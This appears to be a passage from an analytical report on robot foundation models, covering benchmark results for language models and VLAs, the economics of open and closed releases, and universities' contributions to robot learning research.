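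The best closed language models did at least as well as the robot models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the low-cost SO-101 arm and on a pair of YAM arms. Language models made more progress than VLAs in 394 of 901 comparisons, made less in 265, and tied in 242. But Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the VLAs it faced, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

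Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening things and handling cloth, and no system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category. MolmoAct2 had the best comparison scores of the five VLAs in all six categories, yet it completed only 6% to 13% of tasks. A policy can win most of its comparisons and still fail most of its tasks, so a high rating on a test like RoboArena does not mean a robot is ready to use.

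Other evaluators have found similar strengths in language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground also tracks the share of tasks on five older benchmarks that the top policy completes in at least 80% of attempts. That share rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November. Playground offers evaluations to developers, so it benefits from interest in its index.

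The simulated RoboColiseum test, a separate project with a nearly identical name, shows where language models still fall short. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four closed models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. On tasks with more complicated movements, such as opening doors and pouring, all four lost to Paimon, a specialised policy. They were also slow. In one experiment on instruction following, the system averaged 32.5 minutes, and 58 minutes without feedback about errors in its movements.

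These results weaken the argument that robots gain little from frontier language models, and they change what "closed" means for a university. A laboratory can rent GPT-6 Astra on much the same terms as a company, but it can use GEN-1 only if Generalist accepts it as a partner. Language models may also need less robot data. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests them on simulated humanoids. A model can practise each task five times, and all it carries forward is its own notes and code. Its score then comes from ten scenes it did not see in practice. The models learn from practice without human demonstrations.

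### Fine-tuning changes the order

Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the five VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and gave each model 25 attempts per task. The table shows the average success rate over five tasks for each robot.

| Model | SO-101 arm | Franka arm | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
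| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five without task training and first after fine-tuning. Reuss's argument implies nearly the opposite, that π0.5 should have its largest advantage in the zero-shot test because its pretraining data is mostly private. However, the two tests used different versions of the models. The zero-shot versions had trained on a public dataset for each robot. For the SO-101 and YAM arms, that dataset came from MolmoAct2's developers, several of whom also worked on RoboColosseum. Blind comparisons limit bias in the judging but don't remove the benefit of training on familiar data. The fine-tuned versions started from each developer's base model, so private pretraining could affect their results more.

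More data did not guarantee a better result either. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant Group's Robbyant team pretrained LingBot-VLA v2 on about 60,000 hours of data. That is several times what Physical Intelligence used for π0.5's base model, yet LingBot-VLA v2 beat π0.5 on none of the three robot arms, though it made the most partial progress on the humanoid. Each model followed its own developer's fine-tuning recipe, so the data may not explain the results on the arms.

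A model's rank thus depends on the robot and on whether the model gets local demonstrations. It also depends on the number of trials. NVIDIA calculates that measuring a success rate near 90% with a margin of error of two percentage points takes about 1,030 attempts. A policy that succeeds in five out of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. RoboColosseum needed about 1,100 random comparisons before its ranking of eight systems agreed with the final one on 90% of pairs, and nearly 4,800 for 95%. It ran the evaluation with public funding from Singapore and up to 30 full-time operators, although Reuss thought that only companies could run evaluations on this scale. RoboColosseum has also promised academic laboratories and partners 10,000 hours of free testing.

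### Two different gaps

Even a perfect comparison of open and closed models would not measure the gap between universities and companies, because companies release open models too. At least three of the five VLAs in RoboColosseum came from companies, as did all four models in Runway's November table. Spirit AI, which topped RoboArena, raised $222 million in one funding round that June. LingBot-VLA v2 has public weights, but its pretraining included 50,000 hours of robot recordings, about four times the total in the main public robot datasets. A small lead for closed models could just mean that companies are close to one another.

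There is some independent evidence on university models. A1's RoboChallenge results put it more than a year behind Physical Intelligence's released models on a broad set of tasks, although OpenEAI-VLA came close to π0.5 when both had local demonstrations. MolmoAct2 also did well in RoboColosseum's zero-shot test, and its developer, Ai2, is a non-profit that works with university researchers.

Nobody has made the same kind of comparison for GEN-1 or π0.7. Their developers report impressive results, such as GEN-1's 99% success on three jobs, but each company chose its own tasks. Physical Intelligence's newest models are probably better than π0.5, since the company would otherwise have little reason to sell access to them, but people outside the company and its customers don't know how much better.

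### How far the closed systems still have to go

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey from Epoch AI, reviewed 14 tasks in February and sorted them by how close robots were to doing them in practice. It judged each task on the best robot anyone had shown, which avoids the problem of missing entrants.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
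| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have some of the skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots have most of the skills and are fairly reliable in controlled settings | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot | Customers use robots in a few places | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
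| Production | Robots do the work commercially | Picking items in warehouses, inspecting underwater sites |

Only one of the 11 object-handling tasks had reached commercial production, and warehouse operators can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Rivière and Denain considered transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. Few demonstrations tested it, and they advised readers not to assume it unless a developer has shown it. The best exceptions were laundry and bedroom tidying, where Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied homes that were not in the training data.

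Physical Intelligence's robots still struggled with precise work on the "Olympic" tasks, which a roboticist had proposed as a hard test for household robots. The tasks include unlocking a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. The company completed some of them within months, using cameras and no force sensors, and the roboticist told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision alone. But the robots' success rate averaged only about 52%, even with up to nine hours of task-specific data for most tasks. The company demonstrated the key task on a particular lockbox and door, and did not show the robot opening any others.

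Google's closed models had similar limits. A robot learning to tie shoelaces succeeded 70% of the time after 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task, and 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version. Dyna Robotics had the strongest record in paid work. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, though those towels were much more uniform than a family's laundry.

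Robots have improved quickly since February, particularly when they can learn from a few local examples, as GR00T 2 and GEN-1.5 do. After 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts at each of three tasks in RoboColosseum: using a dustpan, operating a microwave and clearing a table. Rivière and Denain expected general language models to help mainly with understanding a job and planning its steps. Eight months later, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were controlling robot arms about as well as dedicated robot models.

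Robots that get no local examples still fail most of the time. In RoboColosseum, the eight open and closed systems together succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at zero-shot tasks that evaluators had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at those rated 9 or 10.

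## Why some companies release robot models and others keep them closed

Companies built most of the strongest open robot models, so the models universities can use depend partly on what companies release. Collecting the data and training a model can cost millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Once the weights are public, anyone can run them, and the developer can charge for little more than hosting. A company therefore usually releases a model only if it expects to earn the money back in another way.

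### What companies gain from a release

NVIDIA sells the chips that train and run robot models. A free model makes robots cheaper to build, and more robots mean more chip sales. If, for illustration, NVIDIA spent $10 million on a model and earned $1,000 on each robot computer it sold, the release would pay for itself after 10,000 extra sales. Those sales would have to come from robots that wouldn't otherwise have used NVIDIA chips. The number is plausible, since Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 alone, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了* (2026).

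In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, with the code for running and fine-tuning it. NVIDIA lists only its own chips as supported, from data-centre GPUs to the Jetson computers that go inside robots, but the licence does not require them. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a version of N1.7 from July, comes under the company's Open Model Agreement. In that agreement, NVIDIA (2026) grants a permanent, royalty-free right to use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially. Users must pass on the licence and copyright notices, and they lose their rights if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model. A laboratory could therefore legally adapt N1.7 to another company's chips, but it would have to do the work itself.

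Earlier versions of GR00T had less clear terms. In the forum post *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a developer of industrial robots pointed out that the code had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence while the weights had a separate NVIDIA licence, and asked whether a business could use them. In *EARLY ACCESS*, its announcement of N1.7 on the same forum, NVIDIA presents the release as removing this obstacle to deploying robots. People who call a model "open source" may be referring only to its code, so a business also has to check the terms for the weights.

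NVIDIA plans to publish the weights and code of its robot model GR00T 2 in December 2026. It had not announced the licence by mid-November, according to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026). The company pretrained the model on about 403,000 hours of egocentric human video and has published 100,000 hours of such video, so outsiders will be able to fine-tune GR00T 2 but not repeat its full pretraining.

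Runway released Praxis-1 in November mainly to win users and to get robot makers to build on its technology. It released the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model, but not the pretraining video. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the model and sell products that use it as long as they keep the notices. Runway said the release would help American leadership in robotics, which it thinks requires models that work with many companies' hardware. It also has a commercial reason, because a robot maker that has adapted its cameras, controls and software to Praxis-1 will find it expensive to switch to another model. Runway invites companies planning a deployment to contact its robotics team. It also made the model work with LeRobot, Hugging Face's free robotics software, which many laboratories already use. The weights have been public for less than a month, so it is too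 early to know whether the strategy works.

Xiaomi makes its money mostly from phones, appliances and cars, and Ant Group from payments and financial services. A good robot model can promote those businesses. Xiaomi published Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August 2026, and TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that the release covers fine-tuning on real robots, deployment and benchmark tests. Xiaomi pretrained the model on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings and then trained it on more than 10,000 hours from various robots. At the Chinese prices used earlier, that data would cost roughly $9 million to $12 million. The release TechNode describes does not include the recordings. TechNode gives neither a licence nor a motive, so promotion is an inference from Xiaomi's business.

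Ant Group's Robbyant team made a similar choice with LingBot-VLA, publishing the weights and code but not the pretraining recordings. Both companies let others copy the model for free but kept the data, which a rival would have to pay to collect for itself.

Recruiting is a plausible motive for releasing models, but it is hard to document. Researchers want other people to use their work, and a well-known model shows applicants what a team can do. However, Runway and NVIDIA don't mention hiring in their release announcements. A company can also build a reputation without releasing weights. Google kept RT-2 private but published a paper about it, and Pete Florence, who helped create RT-2, later founded Generalist. Published papers may therefore attract many of the recruits that people credit to open models.

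### Physical Intelligence's move to an online service

Physical Intelligence sells neither chips nor robots, so the models are its product. It nevertheless published the weights of π0 and π0.5 in 2025, and researchers adopted them widely. According to 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an October 2026 analysis of the company, published papers often use the two models as strong baselines, the existing systems that a new method has to beat. Releasing the weights thus helped a young company make its models a common point of comparison for new methods.

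Physical Intelligence did not release its newest models for download. It announced π0.7 in April 2026, and in October it opened an online service where customers fine-tune its latest models with their own recordings. The company says that adapting a downloaded model is difficult because it takes computing infrastructure and complex data pipelines. It also says it learns how to improve its models by seeing how customers use them. It learns much less from downloaded models, because the laboratories using them have no obligation to report what went wrong.

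The change matters more to researchers than to businesses. The table compares what a researcher can do with an open-weight model, the online service and GEN-1.

| | π0.5 or Praxis-1 | Physical Intelligence's online service | GEN-1, without a partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control a robot | Yes | Yes, over the internet | No |
| Fine-tune with local recordings | Yes | Yes, on the company's computers | No |
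| Examine or change the network | Yes | No | No |
| Repeat an experiment years later | Yes | Only if the company keeps that version running | No |
| Repeat the original pretraining | No | No | No |

A researcher could use the service to find out how many demonstrations the newest model needs to learn to fold a towel. Without access to the network, it would be much harder to find out why the model drops the towel. Students need the weights if they want to replace the action head or test whether the model ignores one of its cameras.

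Physical Intelligence's fine-tuning service could make it easier to compare models, because robot makers can now fine-tune the company's model and a rival's on the same recordings and test both on the same robot. One researcher told 钛媒体 that he wanted to do this to measure how far his own model was behind. Independent tests have not included the newest closed models, and the service could help change that if the company accepts evaluators as customers. The company does not publish a price, and developers have to apply for access and explain what they want to build.

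Customers also have reasons to hesitate before sharing their recordings. An engineer quoted by 钛媒体 said that a robotics company's recordings, especially of failures, are often its most valuable asset. If Physical Intelligence trained on them, they would help improve a model that also serves the customer's competitors. Physical Intelligence has already added recordings from Weave and Ultra to its pretraining data. Other customers' contracts determine whether it may do the same with their uploads.

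The cost may also put off some customers. A Singapore-based entrepreneur told 钛媒体 that robot makers would pay to test the service, but that ongoing fees would look expensive in China, where labor is still relatively cheap. The entrepreneur expects them to use the model to find out what their hardware can do, then decide how to proceed.

### The case for keeping a model closed

Generalist sells its models and has no chip or phone business to promote. It has paid for more than 500,000 hours of recordings. If it published GEN-1's weights, a competitor that hadn't paid for the data could offer the same model at a lower price.

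Keeping a model closed also protects a company's lead. A rival that downloads the weights still lacks the data and recipe for the next version, but it can fine-tune the model and sell the result, as Multiverse Computing's compressed versions of π0.5 illustrate. It could also run the model on its own robots and use the successful attempts as training data. A company can't undo a release, so even if Physical Intelligence stops publishing new models, it can't take back the copies of π0.5 that laboratories already have.

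Figure AI and Tesla build their own humanoids, so their reasons are probably different. They can charge for the model as part of the robot. If either released its model, a competitor could adapt it to a cheaper robot. Both companies can also test their models on their own robots, so they don't depend on outside developers for that.

Investors have put a high price on closed models. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported in October 2026 that Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue, was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said the new service had increased investors' interest. Generalist raised $400 million in June at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026).

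These sums are large compared with the cost of data. At $81 to $111 for an hour of handheld-gripper recordings, $400 million would buy 3.6 million to 4.9 million hours. $1 billion would buy 9 million to 12 million, about what Gasgoo estimates a general-purpose robot needs. Both companies also have to pay for engineers, computers and robots, but the funding could still make their private datasets many times larger than today's. It would also be difficult to raise that much for a model that anyone could download.

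NVIDIA, already an investor in Generalist, joined its funding round. It therefore has a stake in a closed developer while giving away a competing model, which makes sense because it sells chips to both closed developers and users of open models.

### Whether free models make closed ones less valuable

A customer has little reason to pay for a closed model unless it works better than the free ones. Suppose a warehouse robot running a free model needs a person to step in 10 times an hour, and a closed model cuts that to 5. If each intervention takes one minute of a $20-an-hour worker's time, it costs about $0.33. The most the customer would pay for the closed model, ignoring the cost of running the free one, is

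(10 − 5) × $0.33 ≈ $1.67 per robot-hour

If a new free model needs only 6 interventions an hour, the customer would pay at most $0.33 for the closed model, a fifth as much as before, even though the closed model is as good as it was. Better free models thus lower the price customers will pay for a closed model, so its developer has to keep improving it to charge the same amount.

GR00T 2 could have this effect. In NVIDIA's tests, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts at new tasks without any demonstrations. Five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record, raised this to 95%. Much of what a start-up could charge for is adapting a robot to a new job, and GR00T 2 may make that quick and cheap. 易 (2026) argues in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA and the makers of general language models are both putting competitive pressure on robot-model start-ups.

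Language models put less pressure on robotics start-ups for now because they are slow. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 benchmark but took 18.56 seconds per prediction, which is too slow for a robot to catch a sliding parcel. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds, roughly 150 times faster. But GR00T 2 will be free, so speed alone will not protect the start-ups. 易 thinks their best defence is engineering for real workplaces, including precise handling and touch.

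Skild AI's revenue suggests that customers pay for more than a model. Investors valued the company at $14 billion in January 2026, and by September its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year, according to Dina. Open-weight models from NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence were already available by then. Skild also benefits from free tools. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists it among the companies using NVIDIA's robotics technology. Open releases therefore cut closed developers' costs as well as the prices they can charge.

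The funding rounds are weak evidence of how investors see GR00T 2. Bloomberg reported on Physical Intelligence's talks almost two weeks before NVIDIA announced the model on 9 November, and Generalist raised its money five months before the announcement. If GR00T 2 works as well on customers' robots as in NVIDIA's tests, later rounds will be a better measure of its effect on investors.

### Language-model companies enter robotics

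The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot were recruiting researchers to build models for robots, according to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026). DeepSeek advertised for people to give its models "eyes and a body". Moonshot and Z.ai were using recruiters and already had small robotics teams, and MiniMax had posted similar jobs.

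DeepSeek's interest in robotics is recent. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI reviewed 1,604 Chinese AI job adverts and found that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot focused narrowly on language models and products built on them. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) reported that by December DeepSeek wanted a researcher who understood robot data, model training and robot control and could learn from tests on real robots.

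DeepSeek can afford to catch up. It raised 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first funding round, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026). That is more than 18 times what Generalist raised in June. Most of the money will presumably go to language models, but a tenth of it would still exceed Generalist's round.

Like other newcomers, DeepSeek has no publicly known large robot dataset of its own. It could get data through partners. When the robot maker Unitree went public in August, DeepSeek received shares worth about $21 million, and the two companies agreed to work together on AI for humanoids, 凤凰网 reports. DeepSeek also invested in the start-up Grid Robotics in October. Unitree sells many of the robots that laboratories and companies use, so a model tuned to its machines would quickly reach many users.

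DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of their main language models. If they did the same with robot models, universities would gain a new, well-funded source of models, and start-ups that keep their models closed would face another free competitor. But the two companies may keep their robot models closed, because robot data is harder to replace. Language-model companies trained largely on text that others could also collect, while a robotics company that has paid for millions of hours of recordings has more to lose by releasing a model trained on them.

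Google DeepMind, which the Financial Times considers the leader in this field, keeps its Gemini Robotics models closed. It updated them in November and said it was testing them in humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines. So a large language-model company may keep its robot models closed even when it has plenty of other income.

### What would happen to research if releases stopped

If companies stopped releasing new models, researchers would notice little at first, because they could keep using the weights they had already downloaded. The effect would grow as those models aged. Many papers still compare new methods with π0.5, which dates from April 2025. For example, *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Washington and Ai2 with public code, reports that its 6-billion-parameter world action model runs faster than π0.5 and does up to two to six times as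 well as the strongest baselines on difficult two-armed tasks. This shows that a university method has passed the best model its developers could download. Without new releases, such comparisons would become less useful for judging how university methods compare with the best models in use.

Laboratories would also have to do more of the pretraining themselves. They could manage some of it, as OpenEAI-VLA's developers did with public data, but most laboratories want to study one question, such as how a robot should use touch, and start from somebody else's model to avoid spending months building their own.

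Robotics researchers would lose more if companies stopped releasing backbones than if they stopped releasing robot models. OpenEAI-VLA worked much better with the newer version of Alibaba's Qwen backbone than with the older one. A university group can afford to train the robot part of such a model, but not a new language or video backbone of that quality. Researchers therefore depend on companies that may have no interest in robots to keep releasing backbones.

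Companies are unlikely to stop releasing robot models entirely, since NVIDIA earns its money from chips and has a lasting reason to give models away. If other companies stopped, research would depend heavily on NVIDIA's choices about which robots to support and which data to publish. Ai2 would probably keep releasing its models and data because, as a non-profit, it has no product to protect.

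## What universities still contribute, and what limits them

Universities depend on companies for backbones and for most of the strongest open robot models, but companies now build their models with techniques that university groups published in 2023 and 2024. University groups also write most of the papers on robot foundation models. They struggle with labor-intensive work, such as testing a policy hundreds of times on a real robot, and governments have only recently begun to pay for such work.

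### Who produces the advances

The most direct evidence on who leads comes from a working paper by three researchers in economics and business. Kim, Fuentes and Vannuccini (2025), in *When Robots Met Language (Models)*, chose a set of founding papers on VLAs and followed more than 8,500 citations to them in later publications. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, carries Vannuccini's summary of the results, *What are VLAMs doing to Robotics?*

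The early breakthroughs came "overwhelmingly" from company laboratories, often working with universities, while public institutions dominated the technology's later development and spread. Kim and colleagues call this pattern "Bell Labs 2.0", after the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor. Economists usually expect the reverse, with universities doing the basic research and companies turning it into products.

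The summary gives no percentages, and the result depends on which papers count as founding ones. VLAs start from large pretrained networks, so the first ones, such as RT-2, came from companies that owned such networks. A list of founding papers for robot learning in general would probably include more university work. Citations also miss work that companies don't publish. Public institutions may dominate the later literature partly because companies such as Generalist describe their models in blog posts rather than papers.

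Kim and colleagues also examine how Google DeepMind used openness. The company shared datasets, which drew outside researchers into contributing to its ecosystem, and released open-source code, which encouraged them to adopt its standards. It then regained control by keeping its models proprietary. IFR's summary describes this as a gatekeeper strategy. But Google gained less control than that suggests, because the Open X-Embodiment dataset is still public, and a mostly academic team used it to build OpenVLA, which outperformed Google's own RT-2-X.

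Paper counts are a cruder measure, but they show how quickly researchers have moved into the field. Reuss searched submissions to the ICLR conference for the keyword "Vision-Language-Action". The table lists the results alongside total submissions, which come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*.

| Conference | VLA submissions | All submissions | VLA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 1 (rejected) | 7,304 | 0.01% |
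| ICLR 2025 | 9 (6 accepted) | 11,672 | 0.08% |
| ICLR 2026 | 164 | 19,814 | 0.83% |

The figure in the first row is low partly because the term was new. Google introduced RT-2 only two months before the ICLR 2024 deadline, so earlier work on similar policies used other names.

HumanSignal's *What 1,228 Vision-Language-Action Papers Say About the Robot Data Problem* covers papers, including preprints, from February 2023 to June 2026. The number of VLA papers grew fivefold in a year, while the number of all robotics papers grew by 127%. *Bridging Perception, Language, and Action*, which also counts papers on vision-language models that don't control robots, reports a 50-fold increase since 2022 and that American and Chinese institutions dominate.

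Reuss projected more than 2,100 submissions on vision-language-action models (VLAs) to ICLR 2027 but suspected that growth would slow. The conference received about 60,000 submissions in total, according to Hiemstra (2026), even though it had limited each author to 20 papers and newcomers to one. If VLAs kept their 2026 share of submissions, about 500 of these papers would be on VLAs.

Chinese universities write a large part of this literature. Leiphone's *ICRA 2026 现场* reports that 11 of the 20 institutions with the most papers at the 2026 ICRA, one of the main robotics conferences, were Chinese universities. Tsinghua led with 74, and together with Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang it accounted for 212, or about 11% of the 1,882 accepted papers. These totals cover all of robotics and don't measure how important each paper was.

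### Three methods that companies adopted

Universities' contributions are clearest in the companies' own systems, which draw on action chunking, diffusion policy and handheld grippers, all developed by small teams with cheap equipment.

In April 2023 Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn published *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. Kumar was at Meta and the others were at Stanford or Berkeley. The paper describes ALOHA, a system costing under $20,000 in which an operator steers a pair of robot arms by moving a matching pair of smaller arms. It also describes ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence, or chunk, of movements from each set of camera images.

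At 50 movements a second, a ten-second task takes 500 movements. Predicting them in chunks of 100 cuts the number of predictions from 500 to five, which gives the robot fewer chances to drift off course. In simulated tests by Zhao and colleagues, the success rate rose from 1% with single movements to 44% with chunks of 100. To avoid jerks between chunks, ACT can also predict at every step and average the overlapping predictions for each moment. On real tasks, such as putting a battery into a remote control, the robot usually succeeded 80% to 90% of the time after about ten minutes of demonstrations.

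Google DeepMind built ALOHA 2, an improved version of the ALOHA arms, and trained its closed Gemini Robotics models largely on data from them. Zhao was also lead author of the paper on Google's shoelace-tying experiments, in which ALOHA 2 arms were controlled by a model that predicted movements in chunks. Levine and Finn helped found Physical Intelligence, whose π0 model predicts 50 movements at a time.

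Diffusion policy appeared a month before ALOHA. Cheng Chi, Shuran Song and colleagues at Columbia, MIT and Toyota Research Institute adapted the method behind image generators to robot movement. It solves a problem with the simple training described earlier, in which a policy minimises its average squared error. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a cup by moving 10 cm to the left and half by moving 10 cm to the right. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is

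½ × (−10) + ½ × 10 = 0

and the arm goes straight into the cup. A diffusion policy instead starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a movement like those in the demonstrations, so it goes left or right. In the original paper it improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across several benchmarks.

Toyota Research Institute, which co-wrote Chi and Song's Diffusion Policy paper, announced in September 2023 that it had used the method to teach robots more than 60 skills. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and Physical Intelligence's π0 use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Physical Intelligence could also have drawn on image generators, which already used both techniques, but the paper showed roboticists that this family of methods worked well on real arms.

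Chi, Song and colleagues at Stanford, Columbia and Toyota Research Institute published the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) in February 2024. UMI is a 3D-printed gripper with a GoPro camera on top, and its parts cost about $370. A person carries it to a kitchen or café and does the task with it. Software works out the gripper's path from the video, and a robot with the same fingers and camera can learn from the recordings. In one experiment, people recorded about 1,400 demonstrations of arranging a cup, working in 30 places for a total of 12 person-hours. The resulting policy succeeded in 71.7% of attempts in unfamiliar places.

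Other university groups had tried handheld grippers earlier, but UMI made them popular. Xiaomi pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from such devices, and Generalist's wearable recorders use the same idea, though both companies developed their own systems. Sunday Robotics, which Zhao and Chi founded, builds most directly on UMI. Its workers record themselves doing household chores while wearing a glove shaped like the robot's hand.

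In all three cases the authors took the method into industry themselves, by founding a company or working for one. Toyota and Meta employees were also among the original authors, so these were university projects with company help. The roles were often reversed in the breakthroughs that Kim and colleagues studied. None of the three methods needed a large dataset or a large model to show that it worked.

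Ideas that do need large models have taken longer to spread. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* traces world action models to UniPi, which researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Google proposed in 2023. Hardly anyone followed it up for two years. Reuss blamed the compute needed to fine-tune a good video model, which is more than even ordinary VLAs need. By 2026 NVIDIA, Ant Group and Rhoda AI were building world action models, alongside university projects such as Video Prediction Policy.

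### Research that needs little data

Universities may even have an advantage with ideas that take few resources to test. It Can Think's *Interesting Directions in Vision-Language-Action Model Research* argues that academics can try out ideas faster because a company that has spent months collecting data for a flagship model has less room for error.

In 2025, Kaustubh Sridhar and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania retrained one of Physical Intelligence's open models for in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the model's input. Given 10 to 20 demonstrations, the retrained model did better with unfamiliar objects and places without further fine-tuning. A year later, Generalist and Skild reported learning from a single example. Their results were stronger, and Generalist had not trained its model for in-context learning, so scale clearly helped. The Pennsylvania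 team had demonstrated the ability first, but could do so only because Physical Intelligence had published its model's weights.

A Princeton project addressed a problem that affects every developer who starts from an image-and-text backbone. Hancock explains in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control* that training the backbone to control a robot often erases part of what it had learned. The Princeton team rewrote the robot's actions as ordinary text, such as "move left", so that the new training data resembled what the backbone had already learned. Reuss reports that low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, was then enough. Physical Intelligence addressed the same problem by changing the training so that corrections from the action head do not alter the backbone.

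Academic researchers have also found faults that affect company models. HumanSignal cites a test in which robots' movements barely changed when researchers replaced the instructions with meaningless words, because the models had learned to guess the task from the scene. Researchers at Berkeley raised success on navigation by 27 percentage points by writing new instructions for existing recordings, without making new ones. Another study found that a carefully chosen 5% of a dataset recovered 85% to 90% of the performance of the whole.

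These results suit a small laboratory well. However, HumanSignal's conclusion that the field mainly needs better labels deserves some caution, because the company sells data-labelling services and read only the papers' abstracts. Reuss, who sells nothing in this area, also considers data quality one of the most important unsolved problems.

Touch is also neglected, and one batch of 123 papers in HumanSignal's collection contained none centred on it. However, It Can Think describes a model that used touch to get much better at inserting a USB drive. Some university groups also work on whole-body control. Two doctoral students at the University of Illinois wrote ULTRA, a controller that lets a humanoid walk and handle objects from brief instructions. It was a finalist for a best-paper award at IROS, another major robotics conference, according to Leiphone's *这届 IROS 2026 上，具身学术与产业边界正在消融* (2026).

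### The cost of finding out whether an idea works

Robots themselves have become a smaller obstacle. A two-armed YAM station costs $8,000, so ten cost as much as one full-time operator at $40 an hour for a year. Employing that operator for five years would use $400,000 of a $500,000 grant.

Testing takes a surprising amount of this labour. Suppose a student's new method raises a robot's success rate from 70% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the student needs about

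7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

attempts with each version. If an attempt takes three minutes, including putting the objects back, the two versions take 29 hours. One student could do that in a week. But a recipe usually emerges from many small choices, and comparing 20 variations with the original would take about 6,100 attempts, or 38 eight-hour days, for a single task. A company with ten robots and ten operators could finish in four.

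Most researchers run far fewer trials. HumanSignal cites a finding that real-robot tests typically rest on 25 attempts or fewer. With 25 attempts each and success rates near 75%, the margin of error on the difference between two policies is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 25) ≈ 24 percentage points

so the student's ten-point improvement would usually disappear in the noise. The student may then drop a good idea or, just as easily, publish a bad one.

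Simulation is faster than testing on real robots, and according to Reuss, reviewers expect simulated scores anyway. One simulated benchmark, LIBERO, appears in more than 300 of HumanSignal's 1,228 papers. A student who follows these incentives can publish without using a robot. The large number of submissions probably makes this worse, since reviewers can compare two scores in a table much faster than they can judge whether a real-world test was fair.

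Companies also hire the people who know how to do this work. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 reported that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia. In 2011 the two shares were almost equal. Those figures cover all of AI, and the evidence for robotics consists of individual cases. Reuss wrote the ICLR review as a doctoral student in Karlsruhe and now works at NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's author page *Moritz Reuss*. Leiphone reports that Hao Su, known for academic work on robot simulation, has founded a robot company, which presented its newest robot at ICRA. OpenAI was recruiting for a revived robotics team in the same week.

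Many professors work at both a university and a company. Levine still teaches at Berkeley, and Yuke Zhu divides his time between the University of Texas and NVIDIA. Zhu had six papers at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, among the most of any author, according to Paper Copilot's *CORL 2025 Venue Overview*. Students of such professors can get access to a company's robots and computers. Laboratories without a company partner lack that access, so the gap between universities with such ties and those without may be growing too.

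### What public money has paid for

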